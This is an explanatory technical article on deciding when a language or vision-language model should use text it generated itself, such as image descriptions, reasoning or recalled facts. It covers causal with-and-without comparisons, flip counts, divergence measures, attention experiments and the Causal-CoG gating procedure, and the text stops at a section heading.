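# Deciding when a language model should use its own generated text: causal tests and their errors

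## The choice between answering with and without the model's own text

A language model often answers a question better if it first writes some text, such as a description of a picture, a few steps of reasoning, or facts it recalls, and then reads that text as part of its input. But sometimes the text leads the model to a wrong answer when it would have been right without it. Researchers have therefore built methods that run a model with and without the text and compare the results to decide, for each question, whether the text should influence the answer. Two of these methods, Causal-CoG and GEASS, work with vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and answer in words.

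*Causal-CoG* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked whether there is a monitor in a photograph of an airport baggage hall. There are monitors, but they are too small to see, and the model answers no. When the input also describes the scene as an airport baggage hall, the model answers yes, because baggage halls usually have monitors. This inference is weaker evidence than seeing the monitors, and it would give a wrong yes for a baggage hall that had none.

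*GEASS* (Li and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a model's own description of an image harms its answer. When asked the colour of the cap on a milk jug, the model can read it from the image. Its description covers the rest of the scene but doesn't mention the cap. With that description in the input, the model stops using the detail it could read and answers from the description, which can happen even if the description is accurate.

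### Self-generated context

Both descriptions are self-generated context, meaning text that a model writes and then reads as part of the input for its final answer. The direct answer is the model's answer without that text. A gate is a rule for deciding, on a given question, whether to use the self-generated context, discard it or give it partial weight.

Image descriptions are the simplest form of generated text to study, because one short prompt produces them and they are separate from the answer. Li and Zhang use the same description of an image for every question about it, so the description isn't tailored to any particular question.

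For questions of fact, the model's own text can be a recalled passage. For example, the model writes a paragraph about a river from memory, then uses it to answer a question about the river's length. This resembles retrieval, where a system looks up a passage in an outside source, except that any error in the passage comes from the model's own memory.

A model normally writes its reasoning and answer as one continuous text, so a researcher has to separate them before running any test. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) does this with three prompts. The first asks for step-by-step reasoning and forbids the final answer, the second asks for a short answer based on that reasoning, and the third asks for a short answer with no reasoning.

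Models can also write worked examples, which are solved practice problems placed before a new question. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), these examples did slightly better than hand-written prompts on some mathematics datasets but lowered performance on logical reasoning. Models can also store notes from earlier tasks or conversations and look them up later, so a note usually exists before anyone asks the question. *MemGuard* (2026), on models with long-term memory, sorts the resulting errors by cause: an irrelevant note can distract the model, two notes can contradict each other, or the model can misread a correct note.

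### Asking the same question twice

Hard questions may lead a model both to write longer chains of reasoning and to make more mistakes, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that the reasoning causes the mistakes. To find out what the text does, a researcher has to run the same model on the same question with and without the text in its input, holding everything else fixed. Any systematic difference between the two runs then comes from the text.

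Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, ran a strict version of this test on image generators that write a planning passage before they draw. They changed only the passage and kept the generator, the user's prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed the same. *GenMem* (2026), which deals with stored notes, includes a "counterfactual baseline" prompt instructing the model to solve the question with its normal capabilities and no retrieved memory.

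Doctors cannot make this comparison in a single patient. They can see what happens after they give a drug, but not what would have happened to the same person over the same weeks without it. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a tutorial for mental health researchers, calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference": a causal effect is a difference between two outcomes, and only one of them occurs. Trials compare groups instead, which gives the average effect but not the effect on each patient. A cross-over study, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, can reveal individual effects, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the first treatment is no longer acting during the second.

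A language model easily meets that condition, because each run can start from the same fixed state. The text in the input takes the place of the drug. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had a model play respondents to a Bank of England survey, and they call the inflation figures in its prompt an "information treatment". Running a model with and without such a treatment also takes little compute. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* that comparing a network's predictions on two inputs takes only another forward pass (one run of the network), whereas comparing two training settings means training the network again.

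If the model picks its words at random from its probabilities, two runs can differ even when the input is the same, so careful experimenters fix the random seed, repeat the runs or read the probabilities directly. Almost any change to the input can also change an answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and 14.9% of the model's answers changed. Paraphrasing a sentence, which should not affect the answer, changed 14.1%. Without that comparison, the first figure would have looked like strong evidence that the model was sensitive to gender.

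Li and Zhang control for this by adding other text of the same length. On questions about small details, one of their models scored 68.0% with no description and 58.4% with its own. Neutral filler, a description of an unrelated image, and the model's own description with its words shuffled gave scores between 65.3% and 66.4%. So any text would probably have caused two or three points of the drop, and the rest depends on the description's content. This distinction matters a good deal for a gate that treats a large change in the answer as a sign that the text was informative. A gate that only has to choose the better of two answers can ignore it, because the reason an answer got worse doesn't affect which answer is better.

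### Four outcomes and two errors

When the correct answer is known, each question falls into one of four groups. Medical statisticians classify patients the same way. The names in the last column come from *Uplift modeling to determine which fluid-norepinephrine regime results in a postoperative acute kidney injury-free recovery*, which stresses that nobody can observe which group a patient belongs to. A question's group can be found by running the model twice, once with its own text and once without.

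| Direct answer | Answer with the text | Outcome | Error open to the gate | Medical name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Stays right | None | Sure Thing |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective flip | False rejection | Persuadable |
| Right | Wrong | Harmful flip | False acceptance | Do-not-disturb |
| Wrong | Wrong | Stays wrong | None | Lost Cause |

The airport question is a corrective flip, and the milk-jug question is a harmful one. A gate makes a false rejection when it discards text that would have turned a wrong answer correct, and a false acceptance when it uses text that turns a correct answer wrong. The gate's decision affects accuracy only in the two middle rows. If a gate gives the text partial weight, the final answer determines which error, if any, it has made.

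Overall accuracy can hide both kinds of flip. If a description corrects 12 answers out of 100 and makes another 12 wrong, accuracy is the same with and without it, even though the choice to use it determines whether 24 answers are right.

The last row can also hide changes, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another. Zhao and colleagues list a question about fire hydrants among their examples of helpful context. The model first agrees that the hydrants are yellow. After writing a description of a row of orange columns, it says that the hydrants are brown and that they are described as old and rusty, but the description doesn't mention rust. A changed answer needs to be checked against the picture, even if the model gives a reason for it.

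These outcomes are the basis for separating influence from benefit. Influence is how much the context changes the model's answer probabilities, for better or worse. Benefit is how much the context raises the chance of a correct answer. *Methodological concerns about “concordance-statistic for benefit” as a measure of discrimination* sets out three values of benefit for patients: −1 for harm, 0 for no effect and +1 for benefit. The same values apply to a single question with a right-or-wrong answer, where a harmful flip scores −1 and a corrective flip scores +1.

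Running the model twice, with and without its own text, is enough to measure the text's influence on the answer. Measuring its benefit also requires the correct answer, which the system doesn't have when a user asks a real question. The gate has both answers but cannot determine which is right. This is nearly the reverse of the doctor's position, where only one outcome is observed but it is clear whether the patient recovered.

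Researchers get the missing information from benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) concerns retrieved passages, but it labels its questions using the same kind of comparison. The model answers once from the question alone and once with the passage, under the same instruction. Researchers can use such labels to design a gate and count its errors. In use, the gate's only inputs are the model's two answers and the probabilities behind them.

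### Probabilities, entropy and divergence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. For a yes/no question, the relevant probabilities are those of "yes" and "no" where the answer begins. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the airport case the model gives "yes" 0.1 and "no" 0.9 without the description, and "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 with it. The probabilities can change even when the answer doesn't. In an example from Yang and colleagues, "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, and a count of changed answers misses this change in the model's output.

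Entropy measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. Its formula is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$. An even split between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. A 0.9 to 0.1 split has about 0.47 bits, and a 0.99 to 0.01 split about 0.08. If a description moves the model from an even split to 0.9 for "yes", entropy falls by about 0.53 bits, and the description has made the model more decided.

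Entropy does not depend on which answer is ahead. In the invented airport numbers, it is 0.47 bits before and after, although the answer has reversed. A fall in entropy also does not mean that the model has found better evidence. In *Visual Evidence Collapse as the Missing Signal in Adaptive Multimodal Retrieval*, Aslanoğlu argues that a vision-language model can stop relying on the image while its entropy falls, so monitoring only the text would show growing certainty.

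Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which makes it a natural measure of influence. Call the probabilities without the text $P$ and those with it $Q$. The calculation first takes their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, and then measures how far each of the two lies from that average:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

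With base-2 logarithms, the JSD ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no answer in common. In the airport example, $M$ is an even split, so each half of the formula compares a 0.9 to 0.1 split with an even one, and the JSD is about 0.53. The move from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02. Causal-CoG uses JSD to compare the effect of the image with the effect of the description.

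Swapping $P$ and $Q$ does not change the JSD. If the correct answer is yes, a description that raises the probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore gets the same score as one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1, even though the first corrects the answer and the second makes it wrong.

### Deciding before or after the text exists

Some gates run before the model writes its own text. They can use only the question, the image and perhaps the direct answer, but when they reject the text, they save all the computation needed to produce it. This saving can be large for written reasoning. In *Addressing Overthinking in Large Vision-Language Models via Gated Perception-Reasoning Optimization*, Diao, Liu and colleagues describe models that reason at length about simple questions, which wastes computation and can lower accuracy.

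The obvious signal for an early decision is the model's confidence in its direct answer. *Cheap When Confident* tests this idea on geometry questions with diagrams. The system keeps the answers the model is confident in and defers the rest, for instance to a more expensive model. The method depends on the model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, the system keeps that answer instead of deferring the question.

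Xu and colleagues provide some support for looking at the direct result first. A judge scored images from 0 to 2 for how well they matched the prompt. Where the generator had scored 0 unaided, its own planning passage raised the score by 0.61 on average. Where it had scored 2, the passage made no measurable difference (−0.07, standard error 0.07). The researchers could sort the prompts this way because the unaided images had already been scored, whereas a gate in use has to predict which questions the model will fail.

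An early gate also decides before the text is written, so it can't take the content into account. One description of the kitchen table might mention the milk-jug cap and another might omit it, but the gate treats both the same way. A gate that runs after the text is written can compare the answer probabilities with and without it, but this takes more computation. Causal-CoG generated 40 descriptions per question for one of its models and 20 for another before choosing an answer. GEASS writes one description per image, which later questions about the same image can reuse, and uses about 2.3 times as much computation as answering directly.

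The two approaches can be combined. One of GEASS's three signals, confidence in the direct answer, is available before the description exists. A system could check that signal first and write a description only when confidence is low, though GEASS as published always writes one. With stored notes, the model has already done the writing during an earlier task, so the gate can save only the work of looking up and reading the note.

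## Checking first whether the text helps some questions and harms others

A gate can be more accurate than both always using the model's own text and always answering directly only if the text corrects some answers and spoils others. Otherwise, one of those two fixed policies does as well as a perfect gate. Suppose the text corrects 12 answers out of 100 and spoils 7. Always using it gains 5 answers over answering directly, while a perfect gate would gain 12, which is 7 more than always using the text. In general, the most a gate can gain over the better fixed policy is the share of answers corrected or the share spoiled, whichever is smaller.

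Generated text can correct some answers and make others wrong, and these changes can cancel out in average accuracy. To detect them, a researcher has to count the changes in each direction, or compare two groups of questions on which the text should have opposite effects.

### One description, two questions

Li and Zhang compared two groups of questions in a test set called GD-Probe. They used 425 photographs from COCO, a public collection of images with labels and boxes for the objects in them. Each photograph has one question about the whole scene and one about a small object. The scene question concerns the main object, the relation between the main objects, the layout or a count. The object in the detail question covers less than 5% of the image (2.1% on average) and lies away from the centre. For one photograph, the scene question is whether a giraffe is feeding from the tree, and the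 detail question is whether a second giraffe is lying in the lower-left corner. The answer is yes for half of the 850 questions, so a model can't score well by always saying yes.

The model uses the same description for both questions about a photograph. If the description helps with one question and harms the other, the difference must come from the questions, because the quality of the photograph and the description is the same for both.

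Li and Zhang tested four vision-language models: InternVL2-8B, InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and a version of the Qwen model with extra training on written reasoning. The B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's network, and all four models are small by current standards. On average, the description raised accuracy on scene questions from 65.4% to 70.1% and lowered it on detail questions from 70.8% to 63.2%. Overall accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, from 68.1% to 66.7%. Someone who saw only the overall figure would probably drop the description and lose its benefit on scene questions. Using the description only for scene questions would give about 70.5% overall.

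Even among questions of the same type, the description can help some and harm others. Depending on the model, it spoiled 14.4% to 20.9% of the correct answers to detail questions. Even the lower figure is about 10 points of accuracy, more than the net fall of 7.6, so the description must have corrected some answers to detail questions too.

The controls with other text of the same length help narrow down the cause. One used a fluent description of an unrelated image, and the other used the photograph's own description with the words shuffled into nonsense. Neither did much harm, so most of the harm seems to require a readable description of the photograph itself.

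Li and Zhang also added descriptions to every question in two public benchmarks. On HallusionBench, which tests models with visual illusions and with images that contradict what a model has learned, accuracy fell from 61.19% to 51.31% for the reasoning-trained Qwen model and from 66.71% to 59.88% for InternVL3-8B. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, accuracy changed by between -1.4 and +0.3 points. The harm from always using a description depends on the mix of questions.

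### How the description draws attention from the image

Li and Zhang explain these results through attention. When a model produces a word, it assigns each earlier token and each part of the image a weight that determines how much it contributes. The weights add up to one, so anything added to the input takes weight from the rest. When InternVL2-8B answered without a description, it gave 62.4% of its attention to the image. Adding a description reduced the image's share to 47.1%, with 22.3% going to the description. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the image's share fell from 58.0% to 43.5%. These figures are for the upper third of the layers, but the lower and middle thirds showed the same pattern.

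Attention to the part of the image that the question was about also fell. In both models, it fell nearly four times as much on detail questions as on scene questions.

In the proposed mechanism, adding the description to the input draws attention away from the image, so the model relies more on the text. This helps when the text mentions what the question asks about, since the model may have missed that evidence in the image. It harms the answer when the text leaves that out, because the model attends less to a region it could have read and more to text that can't answer the question.

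A shift in attention could accompany wrong answers without causing them. To test for a cause, Li and Zhang changed the weights directly at the moment of answering. They divided the weight $a_j$ of each description token by a number $\gamma$, left the other weights alone, and rescaled everything to add up to one:

$$\hat{a}_j = \frac{\tilde{a}_j}{\sum_k \tilde{a}_k}, \qquad \tilde{a}_j = \begin{cases} a_j/\gamma & \text{for description tokens} \\ a_j & \text{for everything else.} \end{cases}$$

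For example, with InternVL2-8B's average shares, a $\gamma$ of 4 would cut the description's share from 22.3% to about 7% and raise the image's from 47.1% to about 57%.

This change raised average detail accuracy from 63.2% to 72.5%, slightly above the 70.8% reached without a description. Scene accuracy was 70.3%, so the models kept the benefit on scene questions. The result is good evidence that the harm passes through attention, although the recovery may be smaller in practice because Li and Zhang used the value of $\gamma$ that worked best. It also suggests that giving a description partial weight can be better than using it fully or discarding it. GEASS is designed to get a similar effect from the answer probabilities alone, since many fast implementations don't expose the attention weights.

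### Accurate descriptions that leave things out

Coverage means that the description mentions the thing the question asks about. Li and Zhang labelled each question as covered or omitted, using each model's own description, and found that the description helped on covered questions and harmed on omitted ones. The two types of question differ sharply in how often they are covered:

| Model | Scene: covered | Scene: omitted | Detail: covered | Detail: omitted |
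|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 362 | 63 | 102 | 323 |
| InternVL3-8B | 371 | 54 | 104 | 321 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 353 | 72 | 92 | 333 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reasoning-trained | 359 | 66 | 105 | 320 |

The descriptions covered 83% to 87% of the scene questions but only 22% to 25% of the detail questions. The models left out smaller objects more often.

A description can mislead a model by leaving something out, even when everything in it is true. In Li and Zhang's example, the model's description of a bathroom photograph mentions the large mirror, the sink, the person taking a photo, the toiletries and a small black box, but omits a potted plant, a second mirror, a wall painting and a stool. A model that relies on this description may answer that there is no plant, although it could have seen the plant in the image. Checking the description for false statements would not prevent this mistake,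 so a gate for image descriptions also needs to check whether the text is relevant to the question.

The POPE results fit this account. Adding the description lowered recall (the share of objects in the picture that the model said were there) by 1.8 to 4.0 points in all twelve comparisons, which covered four models on three sets of images. Accuracy fell by less because the models also said yes to absent objects less often. Both changes would occur if a model treated objects missing from the description as absent from the picture.

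Coverage and question type overlap so much that it's harder to say how much each contributes to the GD-Probe result. Only the omitted scene questions and the covered detail questions can separate them, and both groups are small. An accuracy near 70%, measured on 60 questions, has a standard error of about six points, so any estimate for the omitted scene questions is rough.

Descriptions also don't always leave out so much. In *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026), four models described an image without seeing the question, then answered from the description alone. Each model's average accuracy across the benchmarks was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when it answered from the image, so the descriptions must have contained most of what the questions asked about. This is compatible with GD-Probe, because Li and Zhang deliberately chose small objects that a description was likely to omit. The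 models in *Perception or Reasoning?* also had no image in the input when they answered, so the description couldn't draw attention away from it. But the result does mean that a developer can't infer from GD-Probe's even split between scene and detail questions how often descriptions do harm in ordinary use, which requires a test on the questions users really ask.

### Passages written from memory

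Text-only questions have no image for the text to compete with, but a passage that the model writes from memory can still mislead it by being wrong. It can also help by bringing up facts that the model doesn't use when it answers directly. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Self-Generated Documents for Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models*, tested such passages with Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion model gave these scores on 500 questions from each of four datasets:

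| Dataset | Task | No passage | One passage | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 52.0 | 49.6 | 56.6 |
| FEVER | Judging whether a claim is true | 77.2 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| HotpotQA | Combining several facts | 32.9 | 34.4 | 37.2 |
| ELI5 | Long explanations | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.4 |

The scores for TriviaQA and FEVER are the percentages of answers that exactly match a reference answer. The other two are F1 scores, which measure how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference.

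The effect differs between tasks, but not simply by whether they require reasoning or factual recall. HotpotQA, which requires some reasoning, gained 4.3 points from ten passages, while FEVER, which is largely factual, gained 11.6. TriviaQA lost 2.4 points with one passage, or 12 questions out of 500, and gained 4.6 with ten. The fall on ELI5 is hard to interpret because a good explanation can use different words from the reference.

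On every task except ELI5, the prompts also differed in their instructions, because only the prompt with passages instructed the model to indicate when the answer wasn't in the context. The model might therefore have failed to give an answer it could otherwise have produced, because its own passage didn't contain it. A cleaner test would use the same instructions in both conditions.

The quality of the passages made a large difference. When Li and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter model ten passages written by the 3-billion-parameter model, its TriviaQA score fell to 39.6. At least 62 of its 260 correct direct answers must have become wrong. This shows how much poor text can harm the model's answers, although the model didn't write these passages itself.

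The averages for the model's own passages don't show how many answers flipped. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, counted flips on TriviaQA for five sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without written reasoning. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all questions, and the last is the percentage of correct direct answers that became wrong.

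| Model size | Corrective flips | Harmful flips | Net gain | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.32 | 5.38 | 6.94 | 21.8% |
| 4B | 12.15 | 5.83 | 6.32 | 14.7% |
| 8B | 11.74 | 7.50 | 4.24 | 14.4% |
| 14B | 10.45 | 6.75 | 3.70 | 11.4% |
| 32B | 10.22 | 6.27 | 3.95 | 10.2% |

Reasoning helped on average at every model size, so the best fixed policy is to use it every time. A gate that always chose correctly when to use it would score 5.4 to 7.5 points higher than that policy. For the three largest models, this gain is larger than the gain from reasoning itself. Reasoning made a smaller share of the larger models' correct answers wrong, but these models had more correct answers to begin with, so such harmful flips were at least as common at 32 billion parameters as at 1.7 billion.

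Some of these flips may be due to chance, since two direct runs can also disagree. Counting the disagreements between two direct runs would show how many flips to expect without any reasoning. Only flips beyond that number are evidence that the text has mixed effects.

When Wang and colleagues read the reasoning behind harmful flips, they often found expressions of doubt, such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". They suggest that more reasoning about a half-remembered fact adds no evidence and can lead the model to confuse one person or thing with another.

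### Recalling facts by writing them out

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B all did better with reasoning switched on when tested on two sets of 1,000 mostly simple factual questions. The use of reasoning is less obvious here than in arithmetic, because a model either has a fact stored, such as the name of the tenth king of Nepal, or doesn't. The researchers then ran a series of controls on Gemini-2.5-Flash to find out why reasoning helped.

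The researchers first replaced the reasoning with the words "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which asks things like who wrote a certain book. They attribute the gain to the extra tokens, which give the network more computation before it has to answer. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. Longer filler stopped helping after a point, and accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

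Filler slightly lowered accuracy on GD-Probe's detail questions, so the mere presence of extra text can raise or lower accuracy. A researcher needs to measure this effect separately for each kind of task before attributing a gain or loss to the content.

The next control tested the content of the model's reasoning. The researchers extracted the facts from it, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and put the rest into the input with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length. On the Nepal question, it wrongly answered Jitari Malla when asked directly. It correctly answered Birendra when given the facts it had recalled about the other kings, but named the seventh king when given filler.

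It is less clear how much the facts add to a single answer. With full reasoning, accuracy was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only one or two points above filler, though these figures come from slightly smaller sets of the questions. The researchers mostly measure the chance that at least one of up to 100 answers is correct, and no amount of filler matched full reasoning on that measure. The single-answer figures matter more for a gate because it usually has to deliver one answer.

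Recalled facts can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% and 32.2% were correct. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy with false facts against its accuracy with true ones and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. These slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the accuracies rest on only ten attempts, and random error in the true-fact accuracies would flatten the slope even if false facts did no harm.

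Choosing only attempts whose recalled facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Checking the facts requires a web search, though, and a system with search could look up the answer directly.

### Larger and newer models

Li and Zhang's image tests stop at 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether frontier models lose small details in the same way. There is more evidence for factual questions. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning raised TriviaQA scores from 45.2% to 60.1% in a 20-billion-parameter model and from 41.4% to 55.1% in a 7-billion one, but only from 11.8% to 12.7% in a 1.5-billion one. They got the direct answers by forcing the models to leave their reasoning empty. Models trained to reason before answering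 may do unusually badly without it, which would make the reasoning look more helpful than it is. Ma and Hewitt also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but only with reasoning on, so its score of 90.8% doesn't show what the reasoning contributed.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ran commercial models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3, with and without written reasoning. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appeared. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts but couldn't reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them when asked directly. Across the models built for reasoning, writing out the reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of those it hadn't stored.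 Reasoning helped more with obscure facts. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points for facts from rarely visited pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones.

These results are strong evidence of corrective flips in large models, but the method of sorting facts hides harmful flips. Calderon and colleagues put every stored fact that a model can recall without reasoning into one category, whether or not the model still gets it right with reasoning.

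Reasoning can still lower the accuracy of newer commercial models on some kinds of question. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reasoning raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Opus 4.6 gained 33.3 points on questions about what a speaker intends and lost 20.0 on questions that depend on the exact scope of a phrase. All the reported changes by question type are multiples of about 6.7 points, which suggests that each type has few questions, so these figures are uncertain. A developer could use such a breakdown to decide which types to test with more questions before building a gate.

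## Measuring how far a description moves the answer: Causal-CoG

When descriptions help with some questions and harm others, a gate needs a signal it can compute for each question. Causal-CoG, which Zhao and colleagues released in December 2023, takes the descriptions' influence on the answer as that signal. It uses the descriptions only if they move the answer probabilities further than the image did.

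One example from Causal-CoG shows the kind of description the gate should reject. The question asks whether the actor inside a red box is named Frank Morgan. The model describes an older man with a thick beard and a fanciful hat, perhaps a wizard at a costume party. This description doesn't help with the actor's name, so it can only distract the model.

### The procedure

Causal-CoG works on questions with a fixed list of answer options and needs no extra training. Zhao and colleagues tested it mainly on LLaVA and LLaVA-v1.5, two vision-language models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters each. For each question, the procedure has six steps:

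1. The model gets the image and the question, with the request "Before answering this question, please give a detailed description of this image." It writes 40 descriptions if it is LLaVA and 20 if it is LLaVA-v1.5. It chooses words partly at random, so the descriptions differ.
2. The model scores every answer option from the question alone, then from the question and the image, and then from the question, the image and one description. It repeats the last of these for each description.
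3. The method calculates the natural direct effect (NDE), which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the probabilities from the question alone and those with the image added.
4. It calculates the same divergence between the probabilities with the image and those with the image and one description. The average over all the descriptions is the total indirect effect (TIE).
5. If TIE is greater than NDE, the method uses the descriptions. Otherwise it returns the direct answer and ignores them.
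6. If it uses the descriptions, it keeps the $k$ with the most influence, usually five. Each one votes for the option that scores highest when the model reads that description, and the vote's weight is the description's own divergence from step 4. The option with the most weight wins.

In Zhao and colleagues' illustration of these steps, the model first answers that there is no train in an image. Two of its three descriptions of the image mention a train, and the third mentions a city bus. When the model answers again using each description, two of the three answers are yes. The final answer is also yes.

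The score in step 2 has to deal with options of different lengths. A model's probability of writing a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers tend to score lower. Causal-CoG averages over the tokens instead. For an option with $K$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_K$ and an input $X$, the score is

$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(t_k \mid X, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})\right).$$

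Suppose the model gives "fire" a probability of 0.4 and then "hydrant" 0.9, while the one-token option "bench" gets 0.5. The model would write "fire hydrant" with probability 0.36, so "bench" is the more likely answer. But the averaged score for "fire hydrant" is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6, which is higher than the score for "bench". Averaging removes the penalty on long answers, but it also favors options whose later tokens are easy to predict from the first. The scores may not add up to one, so they have to be rescaled before the divergence makes sense. The published formula omits this step.

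### The image's two paths to the answer

The names NDE and TIE come from causal inference, the study of how to measure causes and effects. Researchers in that field often draw causal graphs, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. Causal-CoG's graph has four parts: the image $I$, the question $Q$, the description $C$ (for "context") and the answer probabilities $Y$. Arrows run from the image to the description, from the description to the answer, and from the image directly to the answer. The question also has an arrow to the answer, but the question stays the same in every run.

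The image can therefore affect the answer directly or through the description. Writing $Y(I,C,Q)$ for the answer probabilities when the model gets all three inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over descriptions, Zhao and colleagues define the total effect (TE) and its two parts as

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TE} &= \mathbb{E}[Y(I,C,Q) - Y(Q)], \\
\mathrm{NDE} &= \mathbb{E}[Y(I,Q) - Y(Q)], \\
\mathrm{TIE} &= \mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(I,C,Q) - Y(I,Q)].
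\end{aligned}$$

With these definitions, NDE and TIE add up to TE. But the method doesn't calculate them this way. It needs one number for the size of each effect, and a difference between two sets of probabilities is a list with one entry per option. Causal-CoG replaces each subtraction with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For $N$ descriptions $C_1, \dots, C_N$, the quantities it compares are

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(Y(I,Q),\, Y(Q)\big), \qquad \mathrm{TIE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{JSD}\big(Y(I,C_i,Q),\, Y(I,Q)\big).$$

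### A worked example

This example uses invented probabilities for a yes/no question and a single description. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 from the question alone. The probability is 0.40 with the image, so the direct answer is no. Adding the description to the question and image raises it to 0.85.

There is a quick way to find the divergence: take the entropy of the averaged probabilities and subtract the average of the two entropies. For TIE, the average of 0.40 and 0.85 is 0.625, which has an entropy of 0.954 bits. The entropies of the two original splits are 0.971 and 0.610 bits, and their average is 0.790. TIE is the difference, 0.164 bits. The same calculation for the other effects gives:

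| Effect | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Difference | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the image (NDE) | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.007 |
| Adding the description (TIE) | 0.40 | 0.85 | +0.45 | 0.164 |
| Adding both (TE) | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.35 | 0.105 |

TIE is greater than NDE, so the method uses the description and answers yes.

The differences add up to the total effect (−0.10 + 0.45 = +0.35), but the divergences don't. NDE and TIE sum to 0.171 bits, while the total is 0.105 bits, less than TIE alone. The image moved the model towards "no" and the description moved it back past its starting point, but a divergence has no sign, so the two moves can't partly cancel. NDE and TIE as Causal-CoG calculates them are therefore two separate distances rather than shares of one total effect, although their names suggest a decomposition.

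Because TIE is averaged over descriptions, a high value can also mean either that the descriptions move the model towards the same new answer or that they move it in opposite directions. If half the descriptions push the model strongly towards yes and the other half equally strongly towards no, the average difference is zero, but the average divergence is large.

NDE acts as a threshold that changes from question to question. Suppose the model had given "yes" a probability of 0.90 from the question alone, and the image had lowered this to 0.40. NDE would then be 0.214 bits. The same description, moving the probability from 0.40 to 0.85, would have an effect of only 0.164 bits, so the method would answer "no". This is somewhat reasonable, because if the image changed the model's answer a lot, the model probably found something in it, and a description should have to do more to overrule that.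 If the image barely changed the answer, the model may have failed to see what it needed, although NDE is also near zero when the image confirms a good guess. A description can pass the test and still make the answer worse.

The weighted vote can overturn a large majority. Suppose the model writes four more descriptions, each of which lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.40 to 0.30. This small change gives each description an influence of only 0.008 bits. TIE, now the average of five divergences, falls to 0.039 but still exceeds the NDE of 0.007 from the table. "No" would win a plain vote by four to one, but "yes" wins the weighted vote because its single description has a weight of 0.164, against a combined 0.032 for the four "no" descriptions. The weights tend to favour descriptions that contradict the direct answer, since these usually have to move the probabilities further than descriptions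 that agree with it.

### The earlier method behind NDE and TIE

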